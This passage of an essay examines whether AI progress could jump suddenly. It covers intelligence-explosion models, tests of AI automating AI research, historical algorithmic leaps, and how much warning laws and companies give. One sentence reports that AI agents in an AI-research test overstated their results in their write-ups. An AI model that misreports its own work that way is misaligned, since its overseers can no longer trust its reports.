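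The formula also measures leaps against the old trend. If research ran 30 times as fast, five calendar years would contain 150 years of progress at the old rate, and a leap worth 10 to 15 years would add rather little to that. At the loose rate, leaps of this size make up only about an eighth to a sixth of all progress, and faster research would speed up the rest as well. So how abrupt takeoff is depends much more on a than on r.

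A large research speedup is difficult to reach while people still do part of the work. If AI did 75% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would be four times as fast. For a tenfold speedup, AI would have to do 90% of the work, and for a thirtyfold speedup, 97%. The last few percent add the most speed, so steady progress in automation could produce a rather sudden acceleration at the end.

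### Fast growth without a jump

Even without a leap, AI progress could accelerate as better AI did research faster and so produced still better AI. AI Impacts pointed out that each step in this loop would be only a little faster than the last, though the result could feel like a jump to people living through it. It was sceptical that the loop would come to dominate, because feedback loops are common and rarely do, but said that quantitative models could change its mind.

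Researchers at Forethought have since built such models. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), focus on the return to research, meaning the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. If AI does all the research, the number of chips stays fixed, and the amount of research grows in step with efficiency, then a return above 1 means each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before.

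| Doublings of efficiency per doubling of research | Time for each new doubling | Time for ten doublings, if the first takes one month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer than the last | 54 months |
| 1 | The same | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 6.3 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 3.3 months |

Ten doublings are a thousandfold gain. None of these paths contains a jump, but the fastest takes a sixteenth as long as the slowest. Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025) used a central value of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6 in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They gave a 60% chance that full automation would produce more than three years of progress in one year, and a 20% chance of more than ten.

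The main objection is that researchers need chips to run experiments, so a million AI researchers would be of little use if they had only enough chips for ten experiments. The economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this in 2025 with data from four AI companies. In one version of their model, extra researchers could largely make up for a lack of computation. In another, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, they couldn't. Whether the table above is realistic depends on which version is right, and the data don't settle that.

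AI abilities have already grown very quickly without a leap. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) gives the length of tasks that the best models complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would take. That length rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours by May 2026. It grew more than a thousandfold in four years, increasing about eight- to tenfold each year until 2025.

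### Can AI find the ideas?

*When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, reports that some people see the growing use of AI in AI research as the start of full automation, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools. Experiments from 2026 suggest that AI is much better at carrying out experiments than at inventing new methods.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), written for Epoch AI, describes the most direct test, InnovationEval. Researchers asked AI agents to improve how a model is trained, then compared the results with a recent human invention that the agents had never seen, a method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The best agent achieved 15% of the human method's gain, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents' write-ups also overstated their results. However, the test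 covers only one invention, and an agent that fails to match it could still find something equally good elsewhere.

Judging research proposals also seems to be hard for AI. In a test by Anthropic, models chose between two proposals for AI safety research in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' verdicts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two cases in which agents worked on the central question of an unpublished paper. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

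Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents without internet access try to reduce the number of steps needed to train a small language model. The best agents did far better than the others, but none produced a fundamentally new method. Their winning changes all resembled ideas already in the literature.

Measured progress in algorithms hadn't clearly accelerated by August 2026 either. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked at seven long-running measures of efficiency. Gurobi, the integer programming solver, gained 13%, 9%, 13% and 0.6% in its four releases from 2022 to 2025. Stockfish kept gaining about 50 Elo points a year on fixed hardware, and its developers had credited a language model with only one change, which made it 0.6% faster. By contrast, reported security flaws in the program cURL rose from 9 in all of 2025 to 36 in the first half of 2026. METR suggests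 that people may have spent far more on finding flaws, or that AI companies may be keeping their discoveries secret. The note came out before the wave of proofs in October and November, but those proofs have yet to speed up any of the programs it tracks.

In October, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI had automated some parts of the work. But in November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). AI wrote over 75% of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

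The two statements may be compatible, since AI could be helping a lot while other things, such as the supply of chips, keep the overall pace steady. The October finding deserves more weight because it rests on an attempt to measure acceleration, whereas "a major factor" is vague. But the finding may soon be out of date. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimates about a 30% chance that by late 2027 Google DeepMind will report reaching one of its own thresholds for automated or accelerated AI research.

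If AI speeds up routine research much more than the search for new ideas, a single value of a can't describe both. Anthropic thinks this is roughly the case now. The Decoder reports its view that Claude can handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts. That would mostly accelerate gradual progress, but it could also make bundled leaps more common. CPLEX 6.5 became ten times as fast because its developers incorporated thirty years of published ideas. Agents that are good at engineering could implement a similar backlog of ideas in other fields without having any new ones.

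## How much warning past leaps gave

The ideas behind most past leaps were public for years before the large gains came. In the table, the first wait is the time from the publication of the oldest central idea to the large gain. The second is the time from the first strong demonstration to general use, meaning that people outside the original team could use the method. The last two rows show leaps left out of the main count.

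| Leap | Oldest central idea | Large gain | Wait | First strong demonstration | General use | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaff | Clause learning, 1996 | 2001 | 5 years | 1996 | By 2001 | Up to 5 years |
| CPLEX 6.5 | Gomory's mixed-integer cuts, 1960 | 1998 | 38 years | 1993 | 1998 | 5 years |
| AlphaGo | Monte Carlo tree search, 2006 | 2015 | 9 years | October 2015 | Spring 2018 | 2.5 years |
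| AlphaFold 2 | Co-evolution, 1990s | 2020 | About 25 years | Late 2020 | July 2021 | 8 months |
| Discrete logarithms | Joux's two ideas, February 2013 | May 2013 | 3 months | May 2013 | 2014 (users abandon the fields) | About 1 year |
| KataGo | AlphaGo Zero's training method, October 2017 | Early 2019 | 1.3 years | Early 2019 | Early 2019 | None |

The first wait ranges from three months to 38 years, with a median of 7 years. The second ranges from zero to five years, with a median of just under two years. For the four leaps in the main count, the median first wait is 17 years and the median second wait is just under four years.

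The first wait depends heavily on which idea it is counted from. AlphaFold 2 also relied on attention, which became central to language models in 2017, and counting from then would cut its wait to three years. Some ideas were not public when the leap happened. DeepMind described AlphaGo's value network three months after the program had beaten Fan Hui, so until then an outsider who knew about Monte Carlo tree search could not have known that the piece it lacked already existed.

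### What an attentive outsider could have seen

Most specialists didn't foresee the integer programming leap, though anyone who read the research literature could have. Cornuéjols recounts in *The Ongoing Story of Gomory Cuts* (2012) that Gomory published his mixed-integer cuts in 1960 and three years later called them "almost completely computationally untested". They remained almost untested for thirty years, while textbooks described cuts of this kind as elegant but impractical.

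In 1993 Cornuéjols persuaded a doctoral student, Sebastian Ceria, to try Gomory's cuts. Plain branch and bound solved 55% of a standard set of problems, and adding the cuts raised this to 86%. One referee distrusted the results so much that he asked to see the code, and the paper didn't come out until 1996. Ceria added many cuts at once and combined them with branching, whereas Gomory had added one at a time without branching. Ceria also had more stable linear programming software.

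Cornuéjols also reports a 2002 experiment in which Bixby and colleagues switched off parts of CPLEX. Cutting planes as a group made CPLEX 54 times as fast, but Gomory cuts, the most useful of the eight kinds, contributed only a factor of 2.5 when the others were on. This supports classifying the 1998 jump as a bundled leap.

In practice, AlphaFold 2 came with the clearest warning. The first AlphaFold had won the CASP protein-structure competition two years earlier, and AlQuraishi's extrapolation from it was only two years too late. An outsider who extended the trend of one rank a year in Go would also have predicted AlphaGo about two years too late. The direct warning came only six weeks before the match against Lee Sedol, when DeepMind announced AlphaGo's victory over Fan Hui.

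Chaff came with some warning. *Chaff* (2001) reports that Grasp and a similar solver, SATO, already had significant use in research and industry by June 2001. An outsider could have known that clause learning was promising, but not that a much better version was about to appear. The discrete logarithm leap came with almost no warning, since its field had barely progressed for thirty years.

### Ideas that have to wait

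Like Gomory's cuts, the quadratic sieve was not implemented well right away, though the delay was shorter. Pomerance thought of it early in 1981 but had trouble getting anyone to try it, because many people who factored numbers were satisfied with the continued fraction method. Joseph Gerver, who was teaching himself to program, was the first to use it on a large number. In late 1982 Pomerance persuaded researchers at Sandia, an American government laboratory, to run it on a Cray supercomputer, and by 1983 it held the factoring record. Sandia had to scrap an encryption chip that another of its teams had recently built, because the chip relied on the difficulty of factoring numbers of about 100 digits.

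The number field sieve was slow to overtake older methods mainly because people were not yet factoring large enough numbers. Pomerance was not keen on Pollard's 1988 proposal, which seemed to apply to only a few numbers. In 1989 he calculated how fast it would be if someone could extend it to all numbers, and was astounded. Even Leonard Adleman, whose idea had removed most of the remaining practical obstacles, considered the general version speculative around 1990. The method took the general record in 1996. The formula for how its running time grows had therefore given years of warning, but very few people took it seriously.

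### Thresholds that turn steady progress into a jump

An intercontinental missile has no power for most of its flight, so its range depends on its launch speed. If we ignore air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a missile launched at 45 degrees with speed v lands at a distance of v² ÷ g, where g is 9.8 metres per second squared. To cross 1,600 miles of ocean, or 2,575 kilometres, it needs a speed of

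√(9.8 × 2,575,000) ≈ 5,000 metres per second

A missile must reach about 11,000 miles an hour to cross the Atlantic, of which about 8,000 is forward motion, or it falls into the sea. The first missile to make the crossing therefore had to be far faster than any aeroplane, even if rockets had improved smoothly from year to year. After the first successful test in August 1957, the shortest time for sending a weapon from Moscow to New York fell from about 14 hours to 24 minutes.

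Grace points out that someone who watched both trends could have forecast this jump. Rocket speeds were rising faster than aeroplane speeds, and the formula gives the speed a rocket needs to cross an ocean. The 1919 transatlantic flight followed the same pattern, except that the threshold was the range of aeroplanes.

Nobody knows where the important thresholds for AI are, but this matters less when growth is fast. Suppose a job becomes fully automatable once models can complete tasks of some length between 12 and 1,000 hours. By Clark's figures, the best models reached 12 hours in May 2026. If task length grows eightfold a year, as it roughly did from 2022 to 2025, models will reach 1,000 hours in about two years. If it doubles every seven months, they will take nearly four years. A forecaster could give a useful range of dates without knowing the threshold, though this assumes that task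 length is what limits automation.

### A jump as a sign of faster progress

In 14 of the 15 trends where Grace saw a sharp change in the pace of progress, there was also a jump. If the two tend to go together, a jump is a warning that more fast progress may follow. For example, after a superconductor passed 90 kelvin in 1987, the record reached about 125 kelvin by 1988.

But part of this link may come from the way Grace measured jumps, which can make a change of pace look like a discontinuity when data are sparse. Suppose a trend rises by 1 unit a year, then speeds up to 5 units a year, and the next record comes after five years. The record is 25 units higher, so the formula puts it 25 ÷ 1 − 5 = 20 years ahead of the old trend, although there was no jump.

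Jumps also don't always lead to faster progress. The *Great Eastern* remained the largest ship by many measures for about forty years. Among algorithms, AlphaGo and the discrete logarithm methods had much stronger successors within two years, but scores for single proteins barely rose after AlphaFold 2 because they had little room left to rise. A jump is therefore a better warning of faster progress in a field that is far from any limit.

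### What could shorten the wait now

AI agents can shorten the wait between an idea and its implementation. Pomerance needed well over a year to find people with a supercomputer who would try his sieve. In September 2026, two engineers with coding agents broke the factoring record twice in 16 days. A month later, Claude's proof about deterministic factoring used a counting method that had been public for less than a day. With very little effort, agents could also test ideas that specialists have dismissed, as Ceria did with Gomory's cuts. They can do less to shorten a wait for hardware, such as the quantum computer that Shor's algorithm needs.

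Companies can also make discoveries with unreleased models. When OpenAI published its strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming in November 2026, outsiders couldn't tell how long the company had possessed the internal model that found it, or how cheaply that model could produce similar results.

But an announcement about an internal model can give people more warning. When OpenAI reported its gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, it said it would not release a model with that level of mathematical ability for several months. How much warning people get therefore depends largely on what companies choose to announce.

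Some companies have become slower to publish their methods. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Outsiders could read about clause learning and co-evolution before the leaps that used them. If a company keeps every such idea secret, the first public sign of a leap may be the finished system.

But secrecy doesn't always last long. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 without explaining in detail how it had trained the model. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a working method for training reasoning models. Competitors learned from o1 that the approach worked, much as RoseTTAFold's developers had learned from AlphaFold 2.

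### Notice under current rules

A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to top AI models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Most of the six past leaps took much longer to go from demonstration to general use. The median wait was about 21 months, and AlphaFold 2's was eight months. Those demonstrations were also mostly public, so rivals, critics and users could prepare, whereas only the government would get early access under the framework.

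The 30 days also run from the release date. If a company first uses a model for its own research, the most important effects could come before the government sees it.

A California law in force since January 2026 requires safety incidents to be reported within 15 days, and New York will require reports within 72 hours from January 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). These deadlines start only after an incident, so the reports can warn people about a repetition but not about the first event. California's law comes closer to advance warning by also requiring large developers to send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. A sudden gain just after one summary could still go unreported for most of that time.

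### Will people recognise the warning?

*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) argues that no sign before AGI will convince everyone that it is near. Yudkowsky cites a 1968 experiment in which smoke drifted into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks people are afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm helps because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. He expects that people will always be able to explain away signs of AGI, as they can with smoke.

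He adds that even the people closest to a breakthrough often misjudge how far away it is. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, but they flew in 1903. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one. The date of a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed people know, so most experts, who know less, can't infer much about it from how hard the problem seems to them.

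The history of algorithms supports this part of the argument. Specialists dismissed Gomory's cuts for thirty years, and in 2015 many thought a Go program was at least a decade from beating a professional. But in Go and protein structure prediction, simple trend lines were more accurate than specialists' intuitions, with errors of about two years. Yudkowsky underrates trend lines as evidence, though they work only where someone has measured progress steadily.

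Grace (2021) agrees that embarrassment makes people too slow to act, but doubts that they need an alarm. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, a participant surrounded by actors stayed put even though a real fire alarm was ringing. She argues that people usually respond to danger as evidence builds up, discussion spreads and a few individuals risk looking foolish by speaking early. She would therefore look for ways to make caution less embarrassing. The laws in California and New York are evidence for her view, since legislators passed them without any agreement that AGI was near, but they don't show that this gradual process is fast enough.

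A reader's comment on Yudkowsky's essay gives a statistical reason why a warning might never come. Someone who rolls a 20-sided die until it shows a 1 should always expect to need 20 more rolls, even just before the last one. Likewise, if leaps arrive at random at a rate of 1.4% a year, the expected wait is always 71 years, even the day before a leap. The long waits in the table suggest that leaps are more predictable than this, because their ingredients were often visible. An observer could have known that a leap had become possible, but not which year somebody would combine the ingredients.

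Another reader suggests that people respond to fire alarms mainly because they have practised since childhood. On this view, governments and companies could choose a measurable sign in advance and rehearse what to do when it appears. They might still disagree about what the sign meant, but they would already have worked out a response.
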